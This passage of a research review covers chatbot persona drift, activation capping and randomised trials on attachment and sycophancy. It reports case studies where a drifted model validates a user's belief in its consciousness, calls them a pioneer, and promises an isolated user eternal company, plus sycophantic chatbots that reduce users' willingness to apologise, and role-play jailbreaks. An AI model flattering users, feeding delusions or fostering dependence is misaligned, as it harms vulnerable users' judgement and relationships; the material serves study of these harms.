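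A guru-like persona also doesn't have to sound mystical. In the invented conversation at the start, Martin's chatbot told him about his true self and gave him permission to resign. It could have done both in the brisk voice of a career coach. Coaches and consultants are close to the assistant end of the axis, so a chatbot could take on far too much authority over someone's life while moving only a little along it.

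### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues next measured drift over whole conversations. They had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users with short backstories in four kinds of chat: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind and tracked the model's average position on the axis.

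All three models stayed close to their default assistant role during coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. The simulated users in these conversations were not trying to break the chatbot's rules.

The researchers also looked at which user messages came just before replies far from the assistant end. Four kinds stood out:

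- Demands that the model reflect on itself, such as "You're still hedging".
- Demands for an account of its experience, such as what the air tastes like when the tokens run out.
- Requests to write in a particular voice, for example one that hints at spiritualism.
- Emotional disclosures, such as a user's account of their hands shaking in a pottery class.

Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions had the opposite effect. The meaning of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, rather than on the slow slide that "drift" suggests. In one test, Qwen played a broker who traded in inside information. After the user had asked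 enough ordinary questions about investing, Qwen moved back towards the assistant end and refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

This matters for passive use because users who keep asking practical questions unintentionally help keep the chatbot in its assistant role, while those who only confide or ask what it all means may not. However, this is an inference from simulated users, and Lu and colleagues say a study with real people is still needed.

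Distance from the assistant role is a moderate risk factor for harmful answers. The researchers put the model into various roles, then asked a harmful question on the second turn. First replies farther from the assistant end were followed by more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the amount of harm depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

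Lu and colleagues' case studies are closer to the harms this report covers. In one, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and later mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had by then drifted far from its default persona, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and called the user a pioneer. In another, Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever. These examples show that the models can produce such replies, but not how often they do, because the researchers set up the conversations to bring out worrying behaviour.

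### Activation capping

If drift makes harmful replies more likely, preventing it might reduce them. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, sets a floor on the model's position along the axis. At chosen layers, and for every token, they replace the activation h with:

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the floor. When the projection is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes, so capping, unlike ordinary steering, doesn't alter the activations while the model is behaving normally. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the floor is 5.0 and the activation is (2, 1), with a projection of 2.0. The minimum is −3, so the method adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4). The projection is now 5.0, and the component at right angles to the axis doesn't change.

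The researchers tested capping with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, 65% to 89% worked, depending on the model. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%. At that rate, if 80 out of 100 jailbreaks worked without capping, about 32 would still work with it.

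Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and chose these partly because they did well on the same tests, so results might be worse on new jailbreaks and benchmarks. Four benchmarks can also miss many side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured what else changes when researchers steer one behaviour, and found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested. Many of these were changes in how much the model explained. Capping intervenes less often than the steering in that study, but its side effects need an equally broad check.

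In the case studies, capping led Qwen to answer more cautiously when asked whether it was conscious, and to encourage the isolated user to seek other people's company. But Lu and colleagues replayed the original user's messages word for word, so the user never reacted to the new replies. A real person who had been told they were a pioneer might argue with the capped model or switch to one that agreed with them.

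As another check, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated a conversation from Lu and colleagues' work in which Qwen had taken on a persona called Aura, this time capping the activations only while Qwen was writing. As expected, Qwen stayed near the assistant end of the axis during its own replies. But while it was reading the user's messages, its position was almost the same with and without capping. This may be because, during those turns, the axis reflects what kind of person the user is. A reading taken from the user's words therefore may not show which persona the model has adopted.

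### Where long conversations settle

Models can drift from the assistant role toward an *attractor state*, a pattern that conversations tend to settle into even when they begin differently. In the best-known example, Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that appeared when two copies of the model talked to each other freely. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton compared the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism and read out a sample that began, "All gratitude in one spiral".

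Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, write that in more than 90% of such conversations between Claude models, the two copies discussed philosophy, thanked each other warmly and ended up exchanging symbols and very few words. One explanation they relay is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone. If every reply made the tone 10% stronger, it would be almost seven times as strong after 20 replies.

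Ko and Geiping's own experiments used a more ordinary task, in which pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The researchers converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies landed in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. A similar pattern appeared when they removed the instruction to argue for or against, so it didn't depend on the debate format.

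They then paired different models and calculated how far each one's partner pulled it:

α = ((m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A)) / |s_B − s_A|²

In this formula, s_A is where model A ends up when it talks to itself, s_B is where model B ends up when it talks to itself, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B. An α of 0 means that B has not pulled A towards its own endpoint, and an α of 1 means that A has moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average α, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Models also picked up habits from their partners. Those talking to Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, while those talking to Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

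Unlike another language model, a person brings outside concerns such as work, family and tiredness into a chat. Still, these experiments raise a worry about passive use. A user who mostly agrees and asks the chatbot to continue does little to redirect it, so the conversation might come to resemble one between the model and itself, though none of the experiments tested this. They also give a reason not to expect every long chat to escalate, since the models in Ko and Geiping's debates did not simply become more extreme in their opinions.

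It is also unclear whether the mystical attractor is dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, and several reached the "spiritual bliss" state. The researchers then tested the models' safety, including with requests for hazardous scientific information. The models gave their safest answers after conversations that had reached this state.

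Lopez-Sola and colleagues' result suggests that mystical language is not harmful in itself. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding of more harmful answers farther from the assistant role. Their angel and demon personas had already shown that distance alone doesn't determine behaviour, and a serene mystic may be closer to the angel. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues' result doesn't show that a mystical chatbot is safe for someone who believes it has chosen them, because a model that refuses to help with a poison can still tell a lonely man that his family can't see what he sees.

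### The personas that faded over 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found what looks like drift in the opposite direction. They tested whether a model keeps a manner assigned to it. One system prompt asked for a sarcastic, mocking consultant who still gave sound advice, and another asked for a cold, machine-like consultant who showed no empathy. A third condition left the model at its default.

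They used 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every message under all three conditions, for a total of 90,000 replies. Another language model, guided by examples that people had rated, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as harmfulness and empathic language. The researchers then calculated how far each persona was from the same model's default at the same point in the same script:

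D = |score with the persona − score at default|

They averaged these distances over the qualities that mattered for each persona. A shrinking distance means that the persona is fading.

| Persona | Model | Distance in early turns | Distance in late turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 |
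| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The sarcastic persona moved more than halfway back to the default in two models and hardly at all in Gemini. The cold persona became warmer and more humanlike in all three. Both personas faded faster in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment.

Reani and colleagues attribute the persona's fading to the model returning to its trained behavior. That is plausible, but their set-up allows for other causes. They used a sliding window, so in a long conversation the model saw only part of the history and may have lost the early replies that established the persona. The user's messages were also scripted in advance. A real user would probably react to a consultant's mockery over 40 turns, and the reaction might keep the sarcasm going. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the scripts,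 scored the replies and was one of the three models tested, which might also have affected the scores.

This may not contradict Lu and colleagues, who started with the default assistant and found that some conversations moved it away from that role. Reani and colleagues started with a persona that the default assistant would not normally adopt and found that it weakened. Both results could occur if an opening instruction loses influence while recent messages keep theirs. A long run of requests for advice on savings or medication would then pull a sarcastic consultant back towards the ordinary assistant, much as questions about investing did with Lu and colleagues' insider trader.

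The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues compared the model's activations with a fixed axis, while Reani and colleagues compared the text of the replies with a default that could itself change over the 100 turns. If the default assistant becomes more intimate during a long conversation about someone's distress, and the cold persona follows it part of the way, the distance between them shrinks. Reani and colleagues' measure would then show the persona returning to its default, even though both may have drifted along Lu and colleagues' axis.

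A model that returns to its default persona therefore isn't necessarily safer. The cold persona became warmer and more humanlike, which also makes a chatbot easier to become attached to. A user who had asked for a detached adviser would gradually lose one. Neither study followed an assigned guru over 100 turns with a user who believed in it. Such a user's messages would not be neutral and might keep the model in that persona.

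### Tests on other models

Lu and colleagues point out that none of the three models they tested was among the most capable or used step-by-step reasoning. They also relied on another language model to score many of the replies. Later studies have tried other models and methods.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas or habits. They found features that distinguish a detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story, a state they called "Immersive Simulation Mode". In Gemma, one of the main features was active in about 4% of ordinary assistant replies, but in up to 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. The replies sometimes became theatrical,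 with stage directions. Suppressing the feature restored the usual manner. Gemma entered this mode at once, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. These results support Lu and colleagues' finding about emotional disclosure with a different method, although these models are even less like the ones most people use.

Danilov and colleagues also found that a model keeps much of its assistant character when it is assigned a persona. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples, whether the model was speaking as itself, a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. They didn't test a guru persona, but if the same holds for one, the model would make a prophet's claims while still readily telling users that their feelings make sense.

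The broadest evidence on newer commercial models comes from *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 57 long working sessions, mostly programming, from people who had agreed to share them. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session.

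A language model rated how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. In a test based on one long session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points. The shift usually appeared early and did not keep growing. Newer models varied in a September 2026 extension. Claude Opus 5 had the largest shift, at 1.20 points, while Claude Fable 5.1 shifted by 0.16 and GPT-6 hardly at all.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by an average of about 0.17 points according to the main judge, but 0.04 according to a panel of five judge models. The session used for the 23 models was also a transcript written by Claude, so other companies' models may partly have been imitating its voice. Ding and colleagues show that a long context can change how a model talks about itself, such as whether it names a favourite programming language, but this is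 much less serious than a model claiming guru-like authority over the user.

Ding and colleagues found drift in programming sessions, where Lu and colleagues had found almost none. Both results can be true because Lu and colleagues measured replies about code, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. A model can keep to its role throughout a task and still answer such a question differently afterwards.

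Ding and colleagues also tested the axis itself by steering Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a long session. The model's activations moved as intended, but its answers did not become more assistant-like and even scored slightly lower. This weakens the case for treating a position on the axis as a reliable guide to behaviour. It doesn't refute activation capping, because Ding and colleagues added a push at only one layer. Lu and colleagues capped eight layers of the same model and reported that they had to cap several at once to get a useful effect.

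A plain reminder worked better. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange telling the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, along with an example of a brief answer, and Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Part of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the reminder supplied the answer to a question about preferences. But similar exchanges on unrelated subjects, such as converting kilometres to metres, still raised the score to about 2.0. Even a brief change of subject seems to restore some of the assistant's usual manner.

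## What controlled trials show about attachment and reliance

A chatbot can be built for engagement, or drift away from its assistant role, without harming its users. To find out whether it harms them, researchers need to compare them with similar people who used something else. Comparing groups of existing users can mislead, because people who confide in a chatbot for hours may already be lonelier than people who use one for spreadsheets. Controlled trials avoid this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random.

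### One chatbot at five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two controlled trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows an interest in the user's life.

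They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and varied this behaviour with a steering vector, the kind of intervention that Lu and colleagues used to push models along the Assistant Axis. While the model processed text, they changed the activations at one of its layers:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation and v is a list of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues trained v on pairs of replies, one warm and one detached. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly v is applied, and was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the participant's group. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and below 0 it becomes colder and more formal.

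Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them during a conversation. In a test, simulated users asked the model mid-conversation to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. The model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale with strong steering, compared with about 4 points with written instructions.

Steering also changed how sycophantic the model was, which matters for interpreting the trial results. In tests, it gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at a dose of −1.5 and 89% of the time at 1.5. These doses are somewhat outside the range used in the trials, but the difference suggests that participants with a warmer chatbot also had a more agreeable one.

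In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 reached the final session. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

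### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette he will barely enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad participants were that the week's conversations were over, a measure they call "separation distress". Most of their results compare the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0).

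In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People rated the two equally helpful throughout. A company that tested these chatbots for one day would greatly overestimate how much people would prefer the warm ones a month later.

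Wanting followed a different course, with separation distress rising by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at the end of a routine. Separation distress was also 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. People who had spent the month with a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session with one had no detectable effect on that rating a month later.

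Attachment can also grow as excitement fades in a good marriage, so the pattern is not necessarily unhealthy. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned because participants' sense that the chatbot understood them also declined, by an average of 1.7 points a week and faster with warmer versions. Over the whole month, though, people with warm versions felt more understood, by about 10 points.

Questionnaires can be unreliable, so the researchers also watched what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took. Unlike in the farewell experiment with Jessie, nobody told participants to say goodbye, yet 44% did. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly, partly because the coldest version also received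 many goodbyes. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Some may also have said goodbye out of politeness.

### One extra case in 23

Because averages can hide individual differences, Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting the chatbot. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation".

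They expressed the effect of warmth as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine:

NNH = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who used a warm version, one more showed the pattern than would have with a cold version, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Companion apps usually combine warmth with personal conversation, so the researchers also compared people who had both with people who had neither. In that comparison, one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who had both, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

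"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so it could include someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22. Sadness rose for most people as the study ended, so many of the 23% may just have become a little bored. This weakens the 23% figure much more than it weakens the comparison between warm and cold versions, because the study ended the same way for both groups.

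### Why the warmest version wasn't the most attractive

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. To describe this shape, Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve in which Y is the rating:

Y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative, which makes the curve turn down at higher doses. With invented values of 50 for b₀, 10 for b₁, −4 for b₂ and −7 for b₃, the rating is 43 at a dose of −1, 50 at 0, about 53 at 0.5 and 49 at 1. Doubling the dose from 0.5 to 1 doubles the amount the first term adds, but it quadruples the amount the second term subtracts and multiplies the amount the third subtracts by eight.

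The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. People may like a chatbot that asks about their day but be put off by one that claims to remember its childhood. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

Engagement and attachment peaked at the same dose, so a company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to maximise engagement could unintentionally end up with the version that people find hardest to leave. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as their Llama at a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the peak.

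Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their emotional or social health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. People noticed the memory. They rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 among people whose chatbot had no memory. One possible reason memory had so little effect is that warmth creates an impression of it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions still seemed to remember more, by 13 points. Switching off memory may therefore do little to prevent attachment in the first month, though the effect could be different for a companion someone has used for three years.

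### No gain in health

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, where a standard deviation is a unit based on how much people normally vary. The margins of error allow for a true difference of at most about 0.1, which would be very small.

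People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit also shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may have done harm, or the policy debates may have done good. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests the second explanation, since people who debated policy for a month ended up better off than people who had one session, while those who discussed personal matters ended up about the same as the single-session group. This is only weak evidence, because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

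Participants also placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. After a month, the warm versions had raised participants' belief that AI systems in general are conscious by 5 points, though most still believed that AI systems are not conscious.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Because the steering vector made Llama both warmer and more sycophantic, it is hard to tell which quality produced the attachment. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy separately. They gave versions of GPT-4o the same instructions about tone and style but told one to agree with and support the user's views. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second program removed any validation from the neutral version's replies. The researchers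 ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people.

The trials report most results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If the chatbots made no difference, a randomly chosen person from one group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other 50% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 raises this to about 56%, and a d of 0.7 to about 69%.

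The first study asked 228 people what support they would want when they needed advice. They valued understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a real problem with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic one gave its users more of the understanding and recognition that people in the first study had valued more from someone close to them. For recognition of their strengths, the effect was d = 0.73, which means that if one user of each version were picked at random, the user of the sycophantic version would give the higher rating about 70% of the time. The two versions did not differ detectably in the practical information they gave.

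In the third study, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot, then predicted how it would go if they took the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). These effects are real but small. If we paired a random person who used the sycophantic version with a random person who didn't, the first would score higher in about 55 of 100 pairs on expected effort and 57 of 100 on having talked enough.

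The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who either had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot for the study. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do the most damage. People who used the sycophantic version came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale compared with the neutral version.

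They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The 0.19-point gap is what you would see if about one person in five had answered one point lower. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

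Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the drop in satisfaction, because the researchers assigned which chatbot people used but not the size of the gap. They had also planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Of their four main planned outcomes, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The three that did not included intellectual humility and how well people felt understood by other humans.

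In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The four-week trial had a similar result for warmth, in that the version people found more engaging wasn't more helpful.

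### Flattery and the wish to return

A sycophantic chatbot can also change how people see a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated their behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had used the approving version were about one point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points.

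Participants called the approving version of the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. This matters for authority as well as accuracy, because people have more reason to follow an adviser they consider impartial.

Cheng and colleagues added an experiment to the version of their study published in *Science* (2026). They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a conflict and read a reply about it, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. The label did not detectably change how much an approving reply affected people's judgement of the conflict, so knowing that flattery comes from a machine may not protect people from it.

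The word "dependence" in the title overstates what the experiment measured. Participants had no chance to return, and the researchers did not test whether anyone found it hard to stay away.

The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from flattery, because the disapproving chatbot may have produced part of the difference. Being told that you behaved badly can make you more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that effects on how people see a conflict may be smaller when the alternative is a neutral chatbot instead of a critical one. It doesn't contradict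 Cheng and colleagues, because these outcomes are different from feeling in the right.

### The ChatGPT trial and its heaviest users

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

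On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start. But they all used a chatbot, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT helped. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, because people who join a study during a bad month often feel better a month later.

The best-known finding was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did worse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small number of participants used it far longer than required, and that they were more likely to report lower wellbeing than at the start. MIT Media Lab's summary, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, adds that heavy users were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

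The trial randomised who used a voice, but these findings are correlations because participants chose how long they talked. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for anything that happened during the month. A man who loses his job in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the conversations do him no harm. Usage was also low. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

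Comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can mislead about the effects of voice. In ordinary use of ChatGPT, people who used a voice mode were more likely to have emotional conversations than people who only typed, most likely because people who want to talk about their feelings choose voice. When participants were randomly assigned voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that a human-sounding voice draws out people's feelings. According to the MIT Media Lab summary, text users showed more emotional cues per message than voice users.

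In the randomized comparison, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one, which is mildly reassuring. With usage time held equal, people who used either voice also tended to have better wellbeing than people who typed. Prolonged daily voice use was associated with worse outcomes, but here again people chose how long to talk, so the longer use may not have caused them.

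Longer surveys have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of them no longer used chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes another survey in which people who felt isolated used chatbots more four months later and then became more isolated still. Chatbot use might have deepened their isolation, or their lives might already have been getting worse.

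### Compared with what?

Even a well-run trial shows only how a chatbot compares with the alternative the researchers chose. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), argues that people often ignore this when they call chatbots harmful. The chatbot in the *Science* paper looked sycophantic compared with strangers on Reddit and newspaper advice columnists, and its effects looked harmful compared with those of a chatbot instructed to condemn the user. Most people with a problem would turn to none of these. They might ask a spouse who takes their side even more readily, or worry without talking to anyone.

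Several trials with other comparison groups found benefits. Tappin discusses Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for mental health treatment. In a trial of people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Waiting for help can itself make people feel worse, so the comparison may have made Therabot look more effective than it was. But the comparison is realistic for people who would otherwise wait months for help.

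Tappin also describes experiments on loneliness. In one, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts did not. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who didn't. Tappin warns that the researchers excluded some participants because of answers they gave after the conversations, which can bias the results.

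*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, cites a study in which daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it.

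The choice of comparison group explains many of the apparent contradictions:

| Study | What participants used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | A warm version of Llama | A cold version of the same model |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | A sycophantic GPT-4o | Neutral and challenging versions, or no chatbot |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | A GPT-4o that approved of their behaviour | A GPT-4o that disapproved |
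| OpenAI and MIT trial | ChatGPT with one kind of voice or topic | ChatGPT with text, another voice or another topic |
| Therabot trial | A chatbot adapted for treatment | A waiting list |
| Loneliness experiments | A general chatbot | A stranger, YouTube, journaling or one's own thoughts |
| Daily texting study | A companion chatbot | A randomly chosen peer |

Most of the worrying results come from trials that compare one chatbot with another, while the benefits mostly show up when a chatbot is compared with little or no company. These findings can both be true, because a warm chatbot might relieve the loneliness of someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, yet leave them more attached than a plainer chatbot that would have helped just as much.

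Tappin's objection is strong against the claim that chatbots make people worse off overall. To test that claim, researchers would have to know what people would otherwise do with the time they spend talking to a chatbot, and good evidence on this is scarce. The choice of comparison activity can therefore be arbitrary. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games such as Wordle while the others talked to Replika, but few people who want to talk about a divorce would otherwise play a word game.

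The objection matters less to a developer deciding how a chatbot should behave. People will use the product either way, so the developer needs to compare a warmer version with a plainer one, or one that flatters with one that doesn't. The two longer trials tested such differences fairly directly. The more attractive design increased attachment or the preference for AI advice and did not measurably improve wellbeing.

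### Attachment is not yet dependence

None of these trials directly tested whether people became dependent. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and told them when to talk, so their regular return is weak evidence of how much they wanted the chatbot. A more direct test would let people use it freely, then take it away for a fortnight and record what they did instead, including whether they lost sleep or searched for a replacement.

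The measured effects could be early steps towards dependence. People who felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship later, and this link was stronger with warmer versions. But stating an intention on a questionnaire is very different from compulsive use, and four weeks of short conversations is a brief test. Feelings that strengthen over a month might keep growing, level off, or fade once the novelty has fully worn off.

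The trials are also better at detecting small changes in many people than severe harm in a few. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 80% chance of including no cases, yet a product with 100 million users would cause 10,000 crises. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did not affect people with weak social ties more than others, which suggests that the everyday effects are not limited to an obviously vulnerable group. Their result does not rule out a rare and much stronger reaction.

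None of these trials assigned anyone to a guru-like persona. The warm Llama acted as a friend, and the sycophantic GPT-4o supported views that users already held. A guru tells people what to believe and how to live, so its effects might be different. The measures closest to a guru's influence concern advice. People with a warm chatbot scored about 3 points higher on a 100-point measure of reliance, which covered wanting to consult the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than users of the neutral version did.

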